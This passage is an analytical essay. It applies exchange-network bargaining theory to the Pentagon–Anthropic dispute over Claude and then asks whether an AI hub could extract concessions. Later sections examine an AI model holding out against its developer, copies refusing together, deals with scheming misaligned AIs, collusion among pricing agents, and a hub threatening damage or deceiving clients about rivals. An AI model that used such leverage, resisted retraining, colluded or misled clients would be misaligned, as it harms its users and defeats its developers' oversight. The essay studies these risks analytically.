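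The department had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC. 정 says the switch took about two months longer than planned because Claude was part of several systems, but a planned end date in late August implies a delay of little more than one month.

### What the courts have decided

The department had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In August the California court set aside one of the two designations, along with Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. It found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law behind that designation covers sabotage by an "adversary", and the court held that open disagreement over a contract doesn't qualify. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

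The second designation is based on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant under this law because the company shapes what Claude will and won't do. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying she thought the law required deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

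On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Until it does, Anthropic remains excluded from the department's supply chain.

### The dispute as an exchange network

The department could buy from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, and it needed only one model for any given task, so the suppliers were substitutes. Anthropic didn't have to choose between customers, because it could sell Claude to the department and to a bank at the same time. In this it was much like the hubs with no deal limit in the Pennsylvania experiment, which mostly got even splits. Anthropic's many other customers therefore gave it income if it lost the department's business, but little extra leverage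 over the department.

The outside options changed as the rivals took over:

| Time | The department without Anthropic | Anthropic without the department |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Other willing suppliers, but months of work before they could replace Claude on classified systems | All its other customers |
| March 2026 | OpenAI has a deal, but Claude is still in use | Other customers, over a hundred of them worried about the government's measures |
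| October 2026 | Rivals' models have replaced Claude | Other customers, but no part in the department's contracts |

At first, the department's behaviour suggested that it needed Claude. Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply it. Trump announced that the government didn't need Claude, but he also set a six-month phase-out and threatened legal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The California court saw such actions as evidence that officials didn't really consider Anthropic a saboteur. They are also consistent with the department being able to replace Claude, but not immediately.

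The department might have had no outside option if Anthropic's rivals had insisted on the same two limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, but their employers kept dealing with the department. Like the people at the ends of the three-person line, each supplier can gain by accepting terms that another refuses.

### How switching time creates leverage

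An invented example shows how much a switching delay might be worth to a supplier. Suppose a model is worth 1 point a month to a customer over a two-year contract, or 24 points in total. Rivals compete so hard that the customer would keep the whole value of a replacement. If switching takes six months and the customer has no model in the meantime, its outside option is worth 18 points. The supplier's is worth zero, since its other sales are unaffected. Under Nash's rule, they split the remaining 6 points evenly, so the supplier gets 3.

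| Months needed to switch | Months the old model stays in use | Months without a model | Supplier's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| No replacement possible | 0 | 24 | 12 |

A supplier that is hard to replace immediately gets half the value at stake during the time it takes to replace it. This amount doesn't grow with the length of the relationship. In a ten-year relationship worth 120 points, a supplier that takes six months to replace would still get 3 points, while one that could never be replaced would get 60.

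The third row comes closest to what happened. A model already in place keeps running without Anthropic, and Amodei offered to supply the department at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition took. Anthropic had also offered during the negotiations to help the department move to another supplier. It therefore gave up most of any leverage the delay might have brought.

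The supplier could keep some leverage even then, because switching takes work. Trade associations told the California court that contractors had to re-engineer products that included Claude. If such work lowers the customer's payoff from switching by 4 points, the supplier's share rises by 2, whether or not the old model keeps running.

According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", meaning that it depends on getting new versions. An old model loses value as better ones appear, so a supplier that withholds updates gains leverage gradually, which gives the customer time to switch. The leverage lasts only if rivals' new models are worse.

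The department evidently found that it could manage without Claude, though the replacements may not work as well. It could still come to depend on Anthropic again, because a supplier can become hard to replace whenever it has something its rivals lack, until they catch up. In April the company announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work, and officials discussed working with Anthropic on it despite the dispute. News reports at the time said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy the model.

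### Powers that laboratory bargainers don't have

A participant in the laboratory can refuse a deal but can't stop a former partner from dealing with others. Hegseth's ban would have stopped military contractors from dealing with Anthropic. Contractors could normally deal with both Anthropic and the military, but the ban would have made them choose. It would have turned independent relations into negatively connected ones, and the department was the partner that most contractors could least do without.

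Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the $100 million a year its agreement with the department could bring in. Suppose the customer in the example can impose a loss of 20 points on a supplier that refuses its terms. The supplier's outside option falls from zero to −20, and under Nash's rule it gets −7 points instead of 3. The supplier would have been better off never dealing with the customer, but it would still accept, because it would lose 7 points by accepting and 20 by refusing.

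Anthropic refused anyway. It may have expected the courts to overturn the measures, as the California court largely did. It had also told the department that dropping the limits would undermine its founding purpose, and a party that cares enough about a condition may insist on it even when its bargaining position is weak. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic thought it had the stronger position.

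The remaining exclusion is narrower than Hegseth's ban, but its effects may spread. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and risking the label. If so, the remaining suppliers have less bargaining power than one would expect from their number and the quality of their models.

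Outside options may also explain only part of the department's behaviour. If officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic, as the California court found, they may have been willing to pay more to switch suppliers than the contract terms alone could justify. One case isn't enough to separate that motive from ordinary bargaining. The dispute was between a government and a company with its own income, lawyers and contract rights, and Claude was only the product they were bargaining over.

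## Whether an AI's central position would give it bargaining power

If much of an economy's work, trade and decision-making passed through one AI system, the system itself, and not just its developer, might extract concessions by threatening to withhold its service. The experiments give reasons to doubt that a central position would be enough, but research outside the laboratory gives the argument serious support.

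### The case for powerful hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studied the networks that carry money and information between countries. These networks tend to develop hubs because newcomers link to whoever already has many links, and because a messaging service for banks becomes more useful as more banks join it. Users then find it hard to leave, because a challenger has to persuade many of them to move at once.

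Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international transfers. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) describes this kind of power as a bargaining advantage that an actor gets from its position in a network.

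An AI system could become a hub for similar reasons, and its users might also lose the ability to manage without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in human skills once they expect machines to take over the work. This makes machines more likely to take over that work, even before they are good enough at it.

If these arguments all hold, everyone would use the system, nobody could easily leave it, and its users would have forgotten how to do the work themselves. In Emerson's terms, they would be very dependent on it.

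Neither work quite argues that an AI hub would bargain for concessions, though. In Farrell and Newman's account, the power belongs to governments with legal authority over a hub, not to the hub. A government also needs suitable institutions. The United States could collect information from internet companies on its territory but had no comparable means of making them cut off other countries.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people can lose influence without any AI system seeking power or making a threat. Workers and unions lose leverage because employers can use AI instead, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to care what citizens want. In both cases AI substitutes for people, which fits the exchange experiments well, but the bargaining power goes at first to the employers and officials who can choose between humans and machines.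 The argument also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### Who would be bargaining

A developer that sells access to a model bargains like any other supplier, with its own income and other customers. A single running copy of the model has neither, and if it refused to work, the developer could replace it with another copy for the cost of the computing. Each copy is therefore in much the same position as an outer person in a star network with very many rivals.

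Copies that all refused together would form a coalition, and in laboratory experiments coalitions of weak people have often removed a strong person's advantage. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) provides some evidence on whether copies take each other's side. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played the representatives of three groups, and each representative was told to do as well as possible for its own group. One asked for a plan, a second decided which plan would go to a vote, and then all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group got its fallback payoff.

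In each of the 60 games, two copies of the proposer each made an offer, for a total of 120. Of these, 83 would have reduced one group's points, and that group's representative voted no every time, even though the proposer was a copy of the same model. The representatives approved the other 37, which helped everyone.

The copies also had trouble finding offers that benefited all three groups, even though the same model played all three roles. Two of the four plans in each game did, so choosing at random would have produced about 30 such offers in 60 attempts. The proposers made only six, but they made 31 when Ali showed them how many groups would gain from each plan.

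Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a more realistic example. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings, and nobody stepped in once the bargaining had begun. The agents made 186 deals in the version of the market that counted. Although all the agents were Claude models, each bargained for its own user. In the runs that mixed a stronger model, Opus 4.5, with a weaker one, Haiku 4.5, the stronger model got better prices. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers.

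*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which a seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer. This raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but the product was worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer then named a price. The seller had already spent the money, so it had reason to accept almost any offer, and the buyer had reason to make a very low one. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the product.

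The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as buyers and sellers. No buyer offered more than $1,000 when asked what it would pay for a product that the seller had already adapted. No seller adapted the product unless a contract protected the seller from such an offer. The results were the same when both sides were copies of GPT-6.1 Sol. In the human experiment on which the game was based, the seller invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract.

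In all three studies, the agents' instructions or role specified whom to represent. The results are good evidence that sharing a model doesn't override such instructions. They are weaker evidence about a model with aims of its own, because all its copies would share those aims and so would lack the conflicting interests that Ali's representatives had by design.

Copies may also act alike without an agreement. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, every seller in 864 games without effective protection made the same decision, across 32 kinds of business and two wordings of the instructions. If a situation led one copy of a model to refuse an order, it might lead thousands of others to refuse at the same time. A human coalition has to overcome each member's temptation to leave, but identical copies might all respond to that temptation in the same way.

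Copies of an AI that act alike do not necessarily coordinate. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) is about a buyer that sends out several negotiating agents at once. The buyer can easily add agents, but if several reach agreement at nearly the same moment, it can end up with several purchases instead of one. The proposed system leaves the final commitment to a separate manager, which carries out at most one transaction. Copies making demands together would face a similar problem when deciding which of them should accept an offer.

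### Whether users could turn to another model

How much a user loses by switching to another model depends on the task. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives some idea of the loss for negotiation. It reports on 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment.

Together, the companies' best models captured 98.9% of the available gains, before counting the cost of delay, and never accepted a contract that lost money for their side. The companies' weakest models captured 91.0%, and one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations. A client who loses access to one leading model can therefore find a competent replacement from another company, but a client who has to fall back on a much weaker model would need to check its contracts.

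A replacement model may reach agreements just as well but win a smaller share of the gains, which would make it a worse substitute. When top models from different companies negotiated, Google's model kept 48% of the gains as a seller and Alibaba's kept only 27%. If these averages carried over, a seller who switched from Google's model to Alibaba's would lose about 5 points out of 24. This is a rough estimate because the two models faced partly different opponents.

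For narrow tasks, the substitute can be a specialised program instead of a language model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with specialised negotiation programs in a simulated freight market, where shippers look for carriers to transport their goods. The language models did significantly worse than the two best programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

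These language models had no more than 72 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how the leading models would have done. However, the researchers ran them on their own workstation, and no supplier can withhold a model that a client already runs on its own machine. But the client's hardware has to be good enough. One model, deepseek-r1:70b, got a deal in only 2.5% of cases because its answers often took longer than the 90-second limit. A client who kept such a model in reserve would have little practical alternative to its supplier.

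Alternatives also matter only if someone considers them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents that shop for customers in a simulated market. The agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a fast response was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as a better offer. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), some buying agents kept returning to sellers even though they would have earned more on average by not buying. Trade was also concentrated on fewer sellers than in a human experiment with the same setup.

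People represented by weaker agents may not notice that they should switch. In Project Deal, 28 participants had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. Although Opus got better prices, 11 of the 28 preferred the results of their Haiku run. Participants also rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

An early study of monopoly suggests the same. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) scored five older models as buyers on their savings and on how well the purchase matched what they wanted. Their average score for buying a single product was only slightly lower with one seller (1.17) than in an ordinary market with some deception (1.27).

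By contrast, the sellers and buyers in Yao and colleagues' game used all their leverage. The models were much newer and the game was simpler, with exact payoffs and only a few possible moves. Better models will plausibly make more use of alternatives, which would weaken any hub that has rivals, but they would also take more advantage of other people's lack of alternatives.

### A hub with ten clients

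In an invented example, an AI hub serves ten clients, and its service is worth 24 points a year to each of them after running costs. Refusing one client doesn't help the hub earn more from the others, so its fallback is zero in each negotiation. Under Nash's rule, which Rong and Tang use in their definition of a balanced outcome, the hub gets half of what remains of the 24 points after subtracting the client's fallback.

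Suppose an equally good rival has room for all ten clients. The rival would rather earn 1 point from a client than nothing, so competition pushes the client's fallback up to 24 points, and the hub earns nothing beyond its costs. If the rival's service is worth only 18 points, the client's fallback is 18, and the hub and the client split the remaining 6.

| Situation | Client's fallback | Hub's points per client | Hub's total |
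|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good rival | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival whose service is worth 18 | 18 | 3 | 30 |
| Equally good rival, but clients who leave can't come back | 12 | 6 | 60 |
| No rival, but clients can do work worth 12 themselves | 12 | 6 | 60 |
| No rival and nothing to fall back on | 0 | 12 | 120 |
| No rival, and the hub has room for only nine clients | 0 | up to 24 | up to 216 |

The third row applies a doubt like the one Rong and Tang raised about the line of four. A client who leaves for good can bargain only with the rival, which then no longer has to compete. The client can expect only an even split, so its threat to leave is worth 12 points instead of 24. A client can avoid this if, before leaving, it gets the rival to commit to a price.

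Once the rival is gone, the hub's share rises to 12 points, but no further. If the hub withheld service from a client, the client would lose the 12 points it keeps, and the hub would lose the 12 points it earns from that client. Having nine other clients doesn't change this, because the hub can serve them whether or not it serves this one, like the people with no deal limit in the Pennsylvania experiment.

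In the last row, the hub has room for only nine of the ten clients. The client left out will outbid any client who pays less than 24 points, so all of them have to offer more. The hub can then earn 216 points from nine clients instead of 120 from ten. A shortage of computing power could have this effect on a real AI system. A rival supplier wouldn't help the clients much if the two suppliers together had room for only nine, because one client would still miss out and the clients would still compete.

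The hub would get the full 216 points only if its clients competed intensely. Under the rule that people raise their offers by 3 points after missing out and lower them by 1 after getting a deal, the average offer would fall by 0.6 points per round, because nine clients succeed for each one who fails. The hub would have to push for higher offers itself.

The hub has ten links in every row. When it has no rival, its betweenness is always 45, but its total ranges from 60 to 216 points. A map of who uses the hub would therefore leave out most of what determines its bargaining power.

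### Agents that can be left out

Software can serve everyone more easily than a person can, but shortages can still arise on either side of a market. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested how such shortages affect negotiating programs. In their balanced market, nine programs acted as shippers and nine as carriers. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at once, and each could end up with only one partner. The researchers then reduced one side to seven programs.

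One carrier program had learned to negotiate by practising with one customer at a time. It got a deal 62% of the time in the balanced market, and it did better than all eight of its rivals when carriers were scarce. But when shippers were scarce, with seven shippers for nine carriers, it got a deal only 16% of the time, although an average carrier could have got one up to 78% of the time. The program had learned how to get a good price, but not how to get a shipper to choose it over other carriers.

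The program's position in the network didn't change, since every carrier could always deal with every shipper. How well it did depended on whether carriers or shippers were in short supply. The program was not a language model, and the researchers tested their language models separately.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that puts language-model agents in the line of five, or in a similar network where agents can bargain only with certain partners. The closest studies are about which links agents form. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) finds that agents tend to link to those who already have many links, which can leave capable agents out of important channels of communication. Chen, Zhang and Wu report that agents form lasting two-way links when they depend on each other about equally, in line with power-dependence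 theory. In both studies a central agent has more access to information, much like the middle person in Leavitt's line, but neither study tests whether that agent would get a larger share of any resource.

In 1983, the people next to the middle of the line of five never reached the theoretical limit of 20 points. The agents in Yao and colleagues' experiment might reach it if they calculate what everyone would accept. The middle position would then be worth about 4 points. People in that position kept 6.81 in the high-pay groups, so a language model in the most central position could well do worse than a person did.

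### Being the only route

A hub that connects its users with each other could have more bargaining power than one that only serves them separately. An AI system would be such a hub if every order between two companies had to pass through it. In the experiments, unavoidable go-betweens took most of the gains when they could post non-negotiable prices. To do the same, an AI system would need the right to set such prices as well as the central position.

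The simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* helps show where such a position might arise. Some agents represented customers and others represented businesses. All searches, messages and payments went through a central environment, which was ordinary software, not a language model. Customers couldn't buy anything without that environment, but the businesses would hardly have noticed if one shopping agent had replaced another.

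Whoever runs the search in such a market can also influence who trades with whom. The top models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search returned ideal results. An AI model would have this power if it ran both the search and the payments and there was no other marketplace. Otherwise, the company that runs the marketplace has it.

Farrell and Newman make a similar distinction when they compare SWIFT with the oil market. Many countries depend on oil, but it has enough suppliers that no single one can cut a buyer off. If users can get AI from many sources, heavy use of it could be more like heavy use of oil than like use of SWIFT.

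### Whether a model could hold out

Suppose the hub in the example has no rivals, and its clients pay 120 points a year. These points go to the developer. To get some of them, the model would have to bargain with the developer, whose position is very different from a client's.

If the developer can replace the model with an equally good successor at a one-off cost of 4 points, it would still earn 116 points in the first year without the model. The model gets nothing if it refuses, so Nash's rule gives it half of the 4 points the developer saves by keeping it, or 2 points. If the developer could not replace it, the model would get 60. Its leverage over the developer therefore depends on the cost of replacing it, and hardly at all on the ten clients. If there is an equally good rival, the developer earns nothing beyond its costs, leaving no points to share.

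Developers can also retrain a model so that it no longer wants to refuse. No participant in an exchange experiment had anything like this power over a partner. Emerson expected weaker people to improve their position by wanting less of what the stronger one offers, but he didn't consider what happens when one party can decide what the other wants. The objection is weaker if the developer can no longer retrain or replace the model. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, and such a system would bargain more like a company.

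Current models seldom hold out in negotiations. Liang and Xu's agents reached an agreement 98.9% of the time. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in theory, so they were willing to turn down early offers. The patience levels stated in their instructions accounted for 90% of the explained differences in how the two sides divided the gains. In Project Deal, however, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. Liang and Xu told both sides how much each would lose from delay, which changes what a party can expect from waiting in a way that an aggressive tone doesn't. In both cases, people decided how hard the agents should bargain.

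*Making deals with early schemers*, a Redwood Research essay by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, argues that people should make deals with some AI systems precisely because those systems are in a weak position. Early schemers are AI systems that conspire against their developers but are not powerful enough to have a reasonable chance of taking over. In a summary posted in June 2025, Shlegeris suggests that people could pay such systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. Both sides could gain, because these systems might have no other good options. A system able to take over probably wouldn't accept.

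The proposal applies Emerson's reasoning to AI systems. A deal is possible because the system has a poor outside option, whether it has ten users or ten million. A system with a better outside option would want more, and one that could take what it wanted would not need a deal.

A deal of this kind would run into the problem that Yao and colleagues studied. The system would have to reveal its misalignment before getting paid, and the developer would then have what it needed. If the developer were free to change the terms, it could pay almost nothing, and a system that foresaw this would have no reason to reveal anything.

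Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the form of the contract matters greatly. In one version of the game, the buyer had an option to buy at $15,000 and could not make any other offer, and the seller adapted the product in all 288 games. In another version, the buyer could let the option lapse and name a new price. No seller adapted the product, whereas people had invested in 67.2% of pairs under the same kind of contract. Unlike people, these agents apparently gave no weight to a promise that the other side could escape.

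If misaligned systems reason in the same way, a developer's good intentions would not be enough. The developer would need a way to bind itself, such as leaving the payment to an independent foundation. However, products and prices are much easier to check than misalignment, so a contract that works for products and prices may fail for misalignment. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* examines barriers to deals that a small group of developers, researchers or funders could set up. It doesn't assume that they would deal with the same system repeatedly. Without repetition, neither side could build a reputation for keeping its word, as people can when they exchange favours.

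### Rivals that don't compete

Having several suppliers protects a client only if the suppliers compete. In the example with an equally good rival, the two suppliers earn nothing. If they agreed to serve five clients each and not to serve the other's, every client would lose its alternative, and each supplier would get 12 points per client, or 60 in total. But each would be tempted to break the agreement, because it could earn up to 115 points by offering to serve the other's clients for 11 points each while still getting 12 from each of its own.

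There are signs that language models might resist this temptation. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents play a game in which each seller chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises. Economists expect sellers to produce more than would be best for them as a group. When they played several rounds, the agents tended to cooperate instead, and their reasoning often referred to fairness. Being fair to other sellers in this way can be unfair to customers, because it keeps production low and prices high. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) refers to separate research on collusion among language models that set prices.

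These agents were on the same side of a market, while those in Yao and colleagues' contract game were a buyer and a seller who met only once. Repeated contact and a common interest may explain why these agents cooperated while those in the contract game took everything they could. Large AI suppliers would face the same rivals for years, so the results on cooperation are probably the better guide to how their pricing agents would behave.

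Suppliers can also depend on the same model without colluding. If two companies sell services built on one model, a client can use each company's price to bargain with the other. But if the model refuses a certain kind of work, switching companies won't help, and the client has no alternative supplier for that work unless another company uses a different model. Identical decisions by many copies of a model would also matter most in this situation.

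### Alternatives that disappear

Clients can lose their alternatives to the hub if they don't use them. In the example, clients who can do the work themselves pay the hub 6 points for work worth 12. If they let those skills go because the hub is cheaper, they will later pay 12. Each client could foresee this, but keeping staff who rarely do the work is expensive, and the savings come years later.

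Rival suppliers can disappear for a similar reason. A rival whose service is worth 18 points saves each client 9 points a year, even if nobody buys from it, because its presence lowers the hub's share from 12 to 3. But a rival without customers will eventually close, and each client would prefer that some other client keep it in business. Ten clients could therefore lose an alternative worth 90 points a year to them together because none would pay for it alone.

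This objection is stronger than the claim that a hub has power because it is central. It explains how a hub that begins with little bargaining power could gain more without any change in its position. But its clients' alternatives could also grow. Farrell and Newman describe how countries that fear being cut off from a network start to build alternatives. After the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, China's government put more effort into making its own chips. A hub that uses its power openly gives its clients a reason to pay for a rival, so the slow loss of alternatives is more dangerous when the hub makes no demands until they are gone.

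### Threats and deception

Participants in an exchange experiment can refuse a deal and be no worse off than when they started. An AI system with access to a client's money, data or equipment might be able to do damage as well as withhold its work. A client threatened with such damage might give in even if it had ten other suppliers, because none of them could undo the damage. The number of alternatives and the risk of missing out largely explain bargaining power in the laboratory, but they don't measure the power to do damage.

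Deception causes a different problem. A client who asks the hub how good its rivals are is relying on the hub to describe the client's own outside option. If the hub said a rival's service was worth 6 points when it was worth 18, an unsuspecting client would accept 15 points instead of the 21 it should have got. Nobody had deceived the participants in Project Deal who couldn't tell that a weaker model had got them worse prices, so a client could have even more trouble noticing deliberate deception.
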